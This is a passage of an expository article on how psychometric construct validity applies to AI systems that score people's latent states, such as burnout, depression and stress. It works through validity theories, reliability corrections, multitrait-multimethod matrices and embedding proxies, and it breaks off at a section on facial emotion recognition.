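# Construct Validity When AI Systems Score Latent Human States

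## What does it mean for an AI system's score of a person to be valid?

In psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes, construct validity concerns the evidence that a score measures the attribute it names. Psychologists developed the concept in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly and check a test against it. The same problem now arises when employers, clinics and software companies use AI systems to score people's mood, engagement, wellbeing and risk. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the systems that use language models into those that interview a person, those that infer a state from text the person wrote for some other purpose, and those that combine language with speech, facial expressions or physiological signals.

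Suppose an employer connects a language model to its internal chat and email. The model reads one employee's messages from the past month and returns "burnout 7 out of 10". A manager sees the number and has to decide whether to act on it.

### From burnout to a number

The construct is the theoretically defined attribute that the vendor wants the score to measure, in this case burnout. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Burnout is also a latent state, a condition that other people cannot observe directly and have to infer from signs. Those signs, such as a questionnaire answer or a run of curt replies, are called indicators. A criterion is an outside measure or event used to check the score, such as a clinician's interview or a later period of sick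 leave.

Several links connect the employee's condition to the manager's decision, and each link rests on an assumption of its own.

| Link | In the burnout case | What the user of the score assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Burnout, under some definition | Employees differ in a state that fits the definition, and vendor and employer have the same definition in mind |
| Indicators | Word choice, message length, time of sending | Burned-out employees write differently at work, and other causes rarely produce the same differences |
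| Training label | Questionnaire answers from other employees, or annotators' ratings of their messages | The labels track burnout among those employees |
| Score | 7 out of 10 | The model learned the part of the labels that reflects burnout, and the pattern holds for this employee in this workplace |
| Decision | The manager lightens the workload, or does nothing | Acting on a 7 does more good than harm |

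Defining the construct is already difficult because people can use the same word for different things. The World Health Organization describes burnout as a result of chronic workplace stress, with three components: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. A manager who uses "burnout" to mean tiredness has a different construct in mind. Cronbach and Meehl give a similar example, in which one investigator takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second investigator that a test measures aggressiveness can persuade the first that it does not.

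The training label is easier to overlook because developers usually treat it as the truth. Low, Mair and colleagues (2024) observe in *Text Psychometrics* that psychological studies using language-processing models mainly report how well the model predicts human-assigned labels. They call this a double standard because researchers would not publish a questionnaire on so little evidence. A model that predicts annotators' ratings very accurately can also reproduce their errors.

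Cronbach and Meehl saw the same weakness in the criteria of their day. In their example, a researcher uses a psychiatrist's ratings to test whether patients who count the dots in a printed figure are showing "compulsive rigidity". One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid. When asked why, the psychiatrist says the patient was rather easygoing but did lean over to straighten a desk blotter, and that this decided the rating. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots. An annotator who marks an employee as burned out after reading "fine, whatever" is making much the same kind of judgment.

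### Reliable and wrong

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum T + E, where T is the average score a person would get over endless repetitions of the measurement and E is the random error on one occasion. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Researchers estimate reliability from agreement across items, raters or occasions. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting and using a score as a measure of its construct.

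A bathroom scale can be reliable without being valid. If it adds 4 kg to every reading, a person who weighs 70 kg sees 74 each morning, so reliability is close to perfect but every reading is wrong. The extra 4 kg belongs to T in the equation because averaging repeated readings doesn't remove it. The error also doesn't change the order of people by weight, and across a hundred users the readings would correlate perfectly with true weight. To detect the error, someone would have to put a known weight on the scale.

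If the manufacturer had wired the display to a height sensor, the readings would still repeat and would still correlate with weight, since taller people tend to be heavier, but the device would be measuring height. The burnout score could fail in the same way. With random sampling turned off, the model may return a 7 every time it processes the same messages, but this shows only that the computation repeats. The 7 may still reflect how late the employee works. Rewording the prompt tests reliability more strictly, and Li and colleagues list sensitivity to prompts among the main unresolved problems of measuring people with language models.

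A score still needs some reliability to be valid. In classical theory, a score's correlation with any other variable cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate at most 0.70 with anything. But a 2017 review by Flake and colleagues found that reliability was often the only evidence behind a claim of construct validity, according to the online textbook chapter *Validity in Psychological Tests*.

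### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl wrote after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that set out, between 1950 and 1954, what a test's developers should investigate before publishing it. To validate a test by the established methods, a researcher had to accept either a criterion to correlate it with or a definition of the content from which to sample its items. Neither was available for anxiety or hostility. They point out that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept hours since the last meal as equivalent to hunger, because that measure ignores how much energy the animal has spent.

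Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct by the laws in which it occurs, and called the interlocking system of these laws a nomological network. The laws can connect constructs to each other, constructs to things people can observe, or observations to other observations. For a construct to be scientifically acceptable, at least some of the laws must involve observations. Validating a score means placing it in the network, deriving predictions and checking whether they hold.

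Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with a hypothetical test whose author believes it measures proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation alone could also mean that the test measures academic ambition. But scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, so the ambition interpretation now seems unlikely.

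The network can also lead researchers to correct the criterion they started with. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent than touch, and physical theory explained why mercury expands, so the thermometer replaced touch as the standard. A burnout score might in principle become a better measure than the questionnaire that supplied its labels, but its vendor would likewise need both independent regularities and a theory to support it.

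On this account, the vendor of the burnout score would have to state in advance the network of relations it expects. Scores should rise during months of overload and fall after leave, agree with other measures of burnout, and have little to do with vocabulary or native language. When a prediction fails, one cannot tell from the data whether the score or the theory is wrong, though Cronbach and Meehl hold that nobody can maintain a claim of validity against repeated negative results. They also treat validity as a matter of degree. If theorists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with an imperfect laboratory measure of creativity suggests that at least 36 percent reflects creativity, so the true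 share would lie between 36 and 84 percent.

The state of psychological theory limits this approach to validity. Cronbach and Meehl concede that psychology's networks of laws are crude and half-explicit, and that a construct is vague to the extent that its laws are unknown. Few laws about burnout are precise enough for a score to clearly contradict them.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, broadened the concept of validity in papers dating back to 1964 and explained the broader view at length in a 1989 handbook chapter. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) defines validity as "an overall evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on scores. Validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test, so it can change with the population and the setting. Messick combined the older types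 of validity into six aspects of one concept: content, the processes behind responses, the structure of the scoring, generalizability, relations with outside variables, and consequences.

Messick describes two faults that threaten every assessment. The first, construct underrepresentation, means that the measure is too narrow. A burnout model that has learned to detect cynical remarks may miss an employee who is exhausted and polite. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, means that something other than the construct also affects the score. For example, poor readers get lower scores on a test of subject knowledge if it contains difficult prose. Short, flat sentences from someone writing in a second language could raise a burnout score in the same way. Messick adds that irrelevant variance can improve prediction, which matters for AI systems because developers often select them for predictive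 accuracy. If a job requires reading, the difficult prose helps the knowledge test predict job performance, even though it distorts the score as a measure of knowledge. A "burnout" score could likewise predict resignations better because it picks up boredom and outside job offers.

Under Messick's account, the employer would need evidence on all six aspects of validity, or a defensible reason for leaving one out. It would also have to examine the values implied by the score's label. The same number draws attention to the workload if it is called "burnout" and to the employee if it is called "low resilience."

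A list of six aspects gives little help in deciding what to study first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, starts from that complaint: the literature explained how to collect various kinds of evidence much better than it explained which kinds a given case requires. Kane's remedy is to write out the interpretation as a chain of inferences from score to decision, with the assumptions behind each, and to direct research at the doubtful ones. In later work Kane named the usual inferences scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. For the burnout score they would run as follows:

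- Scoring: the 7 follows from these messages by a defensible rule.
- Generalization: another month's messages, in similar circumstances, would have produced about the same number.
- Extrapolation: people whose messages score 7 are burned out, at work and away from the keyboard.
- Decision: the manager's response helps people who score 7.

More ambitious claims need more evidence. If the employer wanted only a summary of the tone of last month's messages, it would not have to extrapolate to a state of the person, and it could skip the most expensive research. Messick welcomed the approach but warned that an argument can omit an assumption without anyone noticing. Kane had examined seven assumptions behind a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, but none concerned the use of a total score, which lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. A burnout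 score of 7 is ambiguous in the same way because it could come from severe exhaustion without cynicism or from moderate levels of both, and employees with these two patterns may need different help.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this development. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. On this view, researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the score rather than correlations with other attributes.

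The difference matters when a third factor affects both burnout and writing. Suppose heavy workloads cause both burnout and short late-night messages, but burnout itself has no effect on how people write. The score would correlate with burnout questionnaires, rise in busy months and fall during leave, so many of the predictions in a Cronbach and Meehl network would hold. The score would still fail the causal condition, because two employees with equal workloads would get the same score whether or not they were burned out. To rule this out, the vendor would have to find cases where burnout changes but workload does not, and check whether the writing changes.

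It is harder to establish that the state being measured exists. Some psychometricians model symptoms as a system whose parts affect one another, with no single state causing them all. For example, poor sleep causes exhaustion, exhaustion causes irritability, and irritability disturbs sleep. If burnout works this way, there may be no common cause for the score to measure, even if the score predicts sick leave well. Kane has objected to this insistence on a real attribute, arguing that in many testing situations "talk of Truth seems hollow". Read literally, the causal definition also counts a score as valid when burnout affects it slightly and workload affects it a great deal, so a user would still have to ask how much of the variation in scores burnout accounts for.

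### Do consequences belong to validity?

Borsboom objects most strongly to Messick's inclusion of the social consequences of testing in validity. In *Frankenstein's validity monster*, Borsboom and Wijsen (2016) separate three questions: whether a test measures what its makers intend (a question of truth), whether an interpretation has enough justification (a question of evidence), and whether anyone should use the test (a question of ethics and politics). They compare merging the three into one judgement to creating Frankenstein's monster, because strength on one question cannot make up for weakness on another. An IQ test does not become more accurate because its use has benefited society, and using it for a bad purpose is still wrong even if it measures intelligence well.

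Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, similarly concludes that the field has used "validity" for two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. Borsboom and Wijsen also cite Cizek's observation that there is no evidence that anyone has ever produced the integrated summary the unified view calls for. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends keeping both interpretation and use in the concept of validity, as the profession's official definition does. An employer buys a burnout score to act on it, and the evidence required depends on the action.

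For Messick, harm counts against a score's validity only when it results from a flaw in the measurement, which is a narrower position than his critics sometimes suggest. If the burnout score is accurate and the company dismisses everyone above 6, Messick would class the harm as a problem of social policy. If second-language writers get high scores because they write short sentences, and lose assignments as a result, the harm comes from construct-irrelevant variance, and Messick would count it against validity. Borsboom could accept the same facts but say that the pattern of lost assignments only helped someone discover that sentence length was driving the score, and that the score would have been equally faulty if nobody had lost anything.

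The two sides largely agree about which scores are defective, but they disagree about whether validity is a fact or a judgement. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* traces this split to two meanings of the word "validity". Messick's best argument is that values enter early, through the choice and naming of the construct, so nobody can postpone considering them until the measurement is finished. The case for separating the question of whether a score measures the construct from the question of whether it should be used is stronger when someone is selling the score. A vendor who calls both questions "validity" can answer one with evidence for the other, citing lower staff turnover as proof that the score measures burnout, or a correlation with a questionnaire as proof that managers should see it.

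### Five sources of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the joint rulebook of the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition remains the usual reference: *Validity in Psychological Tests*, which draws on research from as late as 2025, still relies on it. The *Standards* treats validity as support for a particular interpretation and use of scores, and groups the evidence under five headings:

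- Test content: whether the messages and the features the model uses cover all of burnout, including exhaustion, and little else.
- Response processes: whether employees write as they do, and the model scores as it does, for the reasons the interpretation assumes.
- Internal structure: whether the parts of the score relate to each other as the theory of burnout predicts.
- Relations with other variables: whether scores agree with other measures of burnout and differ from measures of other states, which researchers examine with a set of statistical tests.
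- Consequences of testing: what happens to employees when managers use the scores, including effects nobody intended.

These are kinds of evidence for one argument, and strong evidence of one kind does not make up for a failure in another. The chapter describes a study of science tests for ten-year-olds, in which Noble and colleagues interviewed pupils who were still learning English. The wording of some items led these pupils to wrong answers even when they knew the science. A statistical analysis of the answers alone would probably not have revealed this. Questionnaires that supply training labels can have the same defect. Wolf and colleagues (2025) asked respondents to explain how they had understood a question about compassion, and revised it until 19 out of 20 understood it as intended. This took six versions, and about a quarter of respondents would have misread an earlier one.

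For an AI system, evidence about response processes has to cover both how the person produces the material and how the model scores it. A person answering a questionnaire reads each item and chooses an answer with the construct in mind. The employee in the burnout case answered no questions about burnout and was writing to colleagues about invoices, so the connection between the employee's state and the score depends entirely on the employee's writing habits and how the model scores them.

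### The vocabulary reaches machine learning

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas to a machine learning audience in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many computational systems already contain measurement models, in which designers infer an unobservable construct from observable data, and that designers seldom state their assumptions. For example, a criminal justice tool may use arrests to stand for crimes, even though arrests also depend on where the police patrol. To operationalize a construct is to turn it into something a computer can calculate, and Jacobs and Wallach traced many of the harms that researchers discuss as fairness problems to mismatches between a construct and its operationalization.

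They adapted the psychometric checks for reliability and validity into a list that system designers could apply. The list includes consequences, so they side with Messick in the dispute. They also applied the reasoning to fairness, which is itself a construct with several competing definitions. A team that reports a fairness metric therefore has to show what the metric measures, just as the vendor has to show what its score of 7 measures.

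## Which tests show that a score measures what it names?

Most statistical tests of a score correlate it with other measures of the same construct, measures of different constructs, group membership or later events. Random error weakens these correlations, so researchers have to know how much of it there is before interpreting them. For this reason, they usually start by testing reliability.

### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

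A model that scores text can be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rate 13 features of daily voice recordings from 279 Korean call center workers. They ran 200 transcripts through the model five times each. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the values of repeated scores agree, averaged 0.94 for a single run and 0.987 for the mean of five. Rerunning a transcript does not measure the error that comes from sampling one week's talk rather than another's. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, used six language models to score one-minute diaries from 108 adults. They reported a split-half reliability of 0.70, based on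 comparing two halves of the data. Retesting people after a month is harder to interpret when the construct is a state, because a low correlation may reflect noise or real change.

According to Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to correct a correlation for measurement error. Split the criterion in the same way as the score, so that X = Tx + Ex and Y = Ty + Ey. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they increase the variances of X and Y but add nothing to their covariance. It follows that:

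observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion)

Suppose a burnout score has a reliability of 0.70, the questionnaire used to check it has a reliability of 0.80, and the two would correlate at 0.60 if both were measured without error. Measurement error shrinks the correlation, an effect psychologists call attenuation. The researcher will observe about 0.45, which is 0.60 multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (about 0.75). Dividing 0.45 by 0.75 recovers the 0.60.

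By the same formula, a correlation cannot exceed the square root of a measure's reliability. This limit applies to the criterion as well as the score, so even an error-free score with a true correlation of 1 could correlate at most 0.89 with this questionnaire. People sometimes use the reliability itself as the limit. Kjell, Sikström and colleagues did this in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (2022), where they predicted 608 people's scores on a harmony-in-life questionnaire from their written answers. They compared a correlation of 0.85 with reliability estimates between 0.71 and 0.84 and concluded that the method rivaled the questionnaire's own reliability. The square roots of those estimates run from 0.84 to 0.92, so the correlation is either at the limit or somewhat below it, depending on which estimate one trusts.

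Corrected correlations need the same caution, because they depend on the reliability used in the correction. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between a language model's scores and psychotherapists' best-estimate assessments. Agreement between the therapists was 0.73, and dividing 0.82 by the square root of 0.73 gives a corrected correlation of 0.96. But 0.73 is the reliability of a single therapist's ratings. If the best estimate combines two therapists' ratings, its reliability is about 0.84 and the corrected correlation falls to 0.89.

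The formula also assumes that errors are independent. In the same study, the model agreed more closely with students (0.87) than with the therapists, probably because both the model and the students worked from the same written answers. If an ambiguous sentence misleads both in the same direction, their errors will be correlated, and the correlation between their scores can exceed the ceiling even though the model's score is no better. Criterion contamination, in which a predictor and its criterion draw on the same information, can inflate a correlation in this way.

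### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by very similar methods, and validity is agreement between attempts by very different methods. When Jeong and colleagues rescored their transcripts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, its scores correlated 0.94 with the original model's across workers. That result belongs nearer the reliability end because both models processed the same words and learned from large collections of text.

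Agreement between different methods does not by itself show that a score measures what it names. Campbell and Fiske regard every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores reflect both the trait and the method. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all the scores with one another. The matrix below shows these correlations for depression (D) and anxiety (A). The numbers are invented, and those in parentheses are reliabilities.

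| | D, questionnaire | A, questionnaire | D, clinician | A, clinician | D, model | A, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, questionnaire | (0.88) | | | | | |
| A, questionnaire | 0.55 | (0.86) | | | | |
| D, clinician | 0.60 | 0.32 | (0.75) | | | |
| A, clinician | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 | (0.72) | | |
| D, model | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.49 | (0.95) | |
| A, model | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.88 | (0.95) |

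Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. The model's depression score correlates 0.55 with the depression questionnaire and 0.48 with the clinician's depression rating. Both values are respectable, and a vendor who reported only these could call the score validated.

For discriminant validity, Campbell and Fiske require measures of the same trait by different methods to correlate more highly than measures of different traits by different methods. The questionnaire and the clinician's ratings meet this requirement. Their depression measures correlate at 0.60, while the depression measure from one correlates at only 0.31 or 0.32 with the anxiety measure from the other. The model's depression score does not meet the requirement, because it correlates at 0.57 with the anxiety questionnaire and 0.49 with the clinician's anxiety rating, and so agrees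 with other measures of anxiety at least as well as with other measures of depression.

Method variance shows up as the extra correlation between two traits when the same method measures both. Depression and anxiety correlate 0.55 within the questionnaire but only about 0.32 between questionnaire and clinician. The difference reflects influences common to both questionnaires, such as a respondent's habit of choosing extreme answers. The model's scores for the two traits correlate 0.88. The model may be measuring general distress and reporting it under two names, or an overall impression of the writer may be influencing both ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske cite Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 considered a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality unreasonable.

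They add two stricter requirements. A measure should correlate more strongly with other measures of the same trait than with measures of different traits that use the same method. The model's scores plainly fail this test. The traits should also relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used, but checking this requires at least three traits.

Part of a multitrait-multimethod matrix can be very misleading when read alone. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyze, attitudes toward one's father and toward one's boss correlated 0.64 when both were measured by interview, as they would if people had a general attitude toward authority. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.19. The interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss correlated −0.10. Campbell and Fiske concluded that there was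 no evidence of a general attitude toward authority.

AI scores have had similarly mixed results. Ringwald and colleagues compared language models' scores for five kinds of psychological difficulty with people's daily self-reports, and each score correlated most strongly with the self-report of the same difficulty (0.42 on average). The scores matched clinical interviews less well. The score for disinhibition (impulsive and poorly controlled behavior) correlated 0.32 with the interviewers' rating of disinhibition but 0.50 with their rating of negative affectivity (a tendency toward distress). Ringwald and colleagues note that self-reports had largely similar associations with the interviews, so the language models may not be the cause. Someone who takes the score as a sign of impulsiveness would still be mistaken fairly often.

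Low correlations between different traits are evidence of discriminant validity only if correlations for the same trait are higher. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares profiles from SEANCE, which scores text with word lists, and LangExtract, which uses a language model. Measures of the same trait correlated only 0.06 on average. The paper interprets the similarly low correlations between different traits as evidence that neither method systematically confuses distinct constructs. But two sets of random numbers would produce the same pattern, so the result is not evidence of discriminant validity.

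Depression scores that correlate negatively with life satisfaction and emotional stability may not measure depression specifically, because any measure of general distress would show the same pattern. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) counts these negative correlations as discriminant evidence. Comparison with anxiety is a harder test, and the depression scores in that study had moderate to strong positive correlations with anxiety.

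Depression and anxiety are hard to separate partly because their questionnaires overlap, and a model trained on such questionnaires reproduces the overlap. *ALIGNS* (2025), which uses a language model to map relations between psychological measures, compared the wording of 31 anxiety items and 35 depression items. The average correlation between items' numerical representations was 0.75 within anxiety, 0.78 within depression and 0.68 across the two. For example, the anxiety item "I felt indecisive" closely resembles the depression item "I had trouble making decisions".

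In Kjell and colleagues' study, predicted scores for harmony in life and satisfaction with life correlated 0.96, while the questionnaire scores correlated 0.85. The model seems to distinguish the two constructs less well than the questionnaires do, but measurement error lowers the correlation between the questionnaires. Correcting the 0.85 for this error with the highest retest reliabilities they cite (0.77 and 0.84) gives an impossible correlation of 1.06. The correction may be too large because retest reliability counts changes in mood as error, whereas participants completed both questionnaires in the same study, so the day's mood could affect both. Even so, the questionnaires may distinguish the two constructs little better than the model does.

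Observed correlations reflect both the relations between traits and measurement error. In the invented matrix, the clinician's lower reliability pulls down every correlation in the clinician's rows and columns. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) address this problem by measuring each combination of trait and method with several items. They then estimate the correlations between the underlying variables and use standard errors to test Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. They prefer this approach to the classic statistical model of traits and methods, which often fails to produce a usable solution even on data simulated to fit it.

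### Does the score add anything?

A score can pass these comparisons and still be an expensive way to count words. Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction when a researcher adds the score to information that is already available:

gain = R²(controls + score) − R²(controls)

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a set of predictors explains. If adding a score doesn't raise R², the interpretation depends on the controls, which are the predictors already in the model. A burnout score that explains nothing beyond message length and topic is probably a proxy for them. If the control is a ten-item questionnaire, the score may be valid but redundant, and the employer could ask people instead.

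Jeong and colleagues tested whether the language model's features improved predictions of the call center workers' daily stress. Demographic details, a depression questionnaire, personality traits and word count explained 13.2 percent of the variation in stress among workers left out of the training data. Adding 13 features from LIWC, a standard program that counts words in psychological categories, raised this to 16.9 percent, while adding the language model's features instead raised it to 30.4 percent. Adding both raised it to 31.3 percent.

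The language model clearly extracted more than the word counts did, but two features of the design made the test easier. Apart from word count, the controls were mostly stable characteristics, which cannot explain why the same worker is more stressed on Tuesday than on Monday. The midday and evening prompts also asked workers to describe their stress aloud just before they rated it. The gain therefore shows that the model can extract a description of stress from speech, but not that it could infer stress from an ordinary customer call.

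The study also shows why a single failed comparison is hard to interpret. The language model's anxiety feature correlated only 0.08 with the LIWC anxiety category, despite near-perfect repeatability. The fault may well lie with LIWC's word counts. LIWC does not support Korean, so the researchers had to apply it to machine translations. The language model's anxiety feature also rose on days when workers reported more stress. In a sample of transcripts where the two methods differed most, three clinicians who did not know which method had produced each profile preferred the language model's in 84 percent of their decisions.

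### Known groups and induced changes

In a known-groups test, a researcher compares the scores of groups that should differ on the construct. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups. In the working draft *From prediction to measurement*, Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues scored the intake texts of 601 outpatients at a German university clinic. Patients whose main diagnosis was a depressive disorder scored higher than the others, with a d of 0.46 for the scores from a standard regression model. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen patient from the depressive group would outscore one from the other group about 63 percent of the time.

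A d of 0.46 is modest, but the comparison was fairly strict because everyone in it was seeking treatment. Separating hospital patients from healthy students would be much easier, and a model could do it by detecting age or mentions of medication. The best comparison groups differ in the construct and little else. When a score fails to separate them, either the score is insensitive or the groups differ less than the researcher believed. Plank and colleagues found no difference in scores between patients on sick leave and those able to work, but people take sick leave for many reasons besides depression.

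Changing the state directly gives stronger evidence, because it tests the causal condition that Borsboom and colleagues set for validity. To test a score of momentary anxiety, Low and colleagues propose randomly assigning people to a relaxing or an anxiety-inducing task and then asking them to write about how they feel. A valid score should be lower after the relaxing task. If it is not, researchers can use a separate measure, such as heart rate or a self-report, to check whether the tasks changed anyone's anxiety.

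If participants describe the task itself, a positive result could still arise simply because the model recognizes the topic. Asking both groups to write about something unrelated would help. Researchers could also run the reverse experiment, holding the state constant while changing the style or subject of the text, and check that the score stays the same.

When researchers cannot ethically induce a state such as burnout, they can follow people over time. A score that ranks people correctly may still track changes within each person poorly, so researchers need to test each ability separately. Ringwald and colleagues found an average correlation with self-reports of 0.42 for differences between people, but 0.28 for one person's day-to-day changes. Jeong and colleagues found that workers mentioned other people more on their stressful days, but workers who mentioned others more in general were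 not reliably more stressed than their colleagues. A manager therefore could not rely on such mentions to compare stress between employees.

### Why an embedding does not isolate a construct

Many text scores start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Models usually learn embeddings from large amounts of unlabeled text. Researchers then name a geometric property, such as the distance between two embeddings, after a construct. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not measurement, because text mixes the construct with nuisance attributes such as topic, style, length and authorship.

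A proof supports the argument, and two dimensions are enough to show its idea. Suppose two numbers generate each message: c, the writer's burnout, and z, how much the message is about accounting. The two are unrelated, and each follows a standard bell curve. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers, (c + z)/√2 and (z − c)/√2, which are also unrelated and follow standard bell curves. A generator that takes the new numbers and first turns the axes back produces the same messages with the same probabilities, so a training method that depends only on those probabilities has no basis for selecting the original axes. The first new number correlates 0.71 with both burnout and accounting.

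Li and colleagues conclude that any proxy computed from such an embedding contains method variance, but the proof shows only that, without further assumptions, a coordinate is not guaranteed to match the construct. A particular coordinate still might. The proof also depends on the bell curves, because their symmetry makes the rotation undetectable. Rotation destroys no information, so burnout is still in the embedding, but nobody can tell from unlabeled text which direction it lies in.

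Comparing whole embeddings, a common practice, can still mislead even when the construct's direction is known. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings, with 1 meaning the same direction. Suppose two messages have the same topic component, of length 3, and opposite construct components, +1 and −1. Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, so they score as similar despite being opposites on the construct. Li and colleagues argue that a larger model does not necessarily help, because an encoder that captures everything in a text also captures the nuisance attributes.

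Among other remedies, *The Proxy Presumption* proposes subtracting a baseline, but it does not test the method. A language model rewrites the text to remove signs of the construct but keep the topic, and the rewrite's score is subtracted from the original's. For example, "I can't face another audit" might become "There is another audit next week". If the original scores 0.72 and the rewrite 0.50, the estimate is 0.22, and the part due to audits should cancel out. This works only if topic and construct contribute roughly additively to the score and the rewrite changes nothing else. If the rewrite is also shorter and more formal, the estimate would include the effect of that difference in style.

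The paper also proposes a "validity card" for researchers to publish with any such score:

| Entry | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Vary the embedding model, prompt wording and averaging rule, and compute the intraclass correlation | Defensible choices change the score |
| Convergent validity | Compare the score with an independent measure, such as expert ratings, and report that measure's reliability | Weak agreement with a reliable measure |
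| Discriminant and incremental validity | Predict the score from topic, style and length, then check whether it adds to them in predicting a human label | Nuisance attributes explain most of the score, or the gain depends on which ones the researcher includes |
| Known groups (optional) | Compare texts that experts agree are high or low on the construct | Little separation |
| Criterion-related evidence | Predict a later outcome, and also one the construct should not affect | The score predicts the implausible outcome |

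Li and colleagues ran two of these tests on a score of gratitude in GoEmotions, a collection of short texts with emotion labels. Eight variants of the scoring method agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85. But a set of topic variables explained 78 percent of the variation in the score. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the score largely depends on attributes it isn't meant to measure.

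That reading is doubtful for this example. The topic variables summarize which words occur in a text, and the highest-scoring texts were phrases like "Thanks!!". The word "thanks" is an indicator of gratitude, so controlling for it removes part of the construct. Topic and style variables alone ranked a grateful text above one that was not grateful 96.6 percent of the time, and adding the score raised this to 98.3 percent. The discriminant test depends on how well researchers have first decided what belongs to the construct. That decision is harder for burnout, because complaints about workload could be a symptom, a cause or merely a topic.

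Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose text measures of social constructs. Eleven fully reported some form of reliability, one established convergent validity, and none fully demonstrated discriminant validity. The exact counts are uncertain because the categories were coarse and the reviewers did not report how well independent coders agreed. But the counts match the older complaint that researchers often test only reliability.

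### What labels repair

The rotation proof concerns representations learned without labels. If a researcher has questionnaire scores for some of the writers, a regression can remove the ambiguity about rotation by finding the direction in the embedding that best predicts those scores. But the regression will use any information that improves the prediction. Plank and colleagues point out that language also reflects age, gender, income and education, which are all related to depression. They compare the result to a depression questionnaire that includes gender as an item because diagnoses are more common among women. Such an item could improve prediction across a population, but it would not show whether a particular woman is depressed.

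Labels also pass on their own errors, and testing the model on more labels from the same source will not expose them.

One way to look for borrowed correlates is to test the model on a different kind of text, where they may be absent or work differently. Plank and colleagues trained a regression on 500 people's descriptions of their own depression, using a method from *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (Gu, Kjell and colleagues, 2025). Its scores correlated with depression questionnaire scores at 0.69 for people in that group left out of training, 0.37 for Reddit users and 0.19 for the clinic's patients. Scores from a model trained on the posts of 80 Reddit users barely correlated with the patients' questionnaire scores (0.07).

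Plank and colleagues acknowledge that these drops have two possible causes. The model may have relied on correlates of depression specific to its training texts, or people may express depression differently when they describe symptoms, post online and fill in an intake form. Good transfer is not conclusive either, because the model could be relying on a correlate, such as gender, that is present in every setting.

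The proof also doesn't cover a language model that scores burnout directly from a prompt, because the prompt names the construct and may define it. Like labels, this information guides the model's scoring, but the model may still treat short sentences or late-night messages as signs of burnout. Its scores therefore need the same discriminant tests and experiments as those from a trained regression.

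## Do facial movements reveal what a person feels?

If the employer in the burnout case also ran emotion software on its video calls, the software would first measure how the employee's facial muscles moved, then label the pattern of movement with an emotion. Only the label would be a claim about a latent state, because the movements are visible and anyone could check the measurements against the recording.

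### From muscles to emotions

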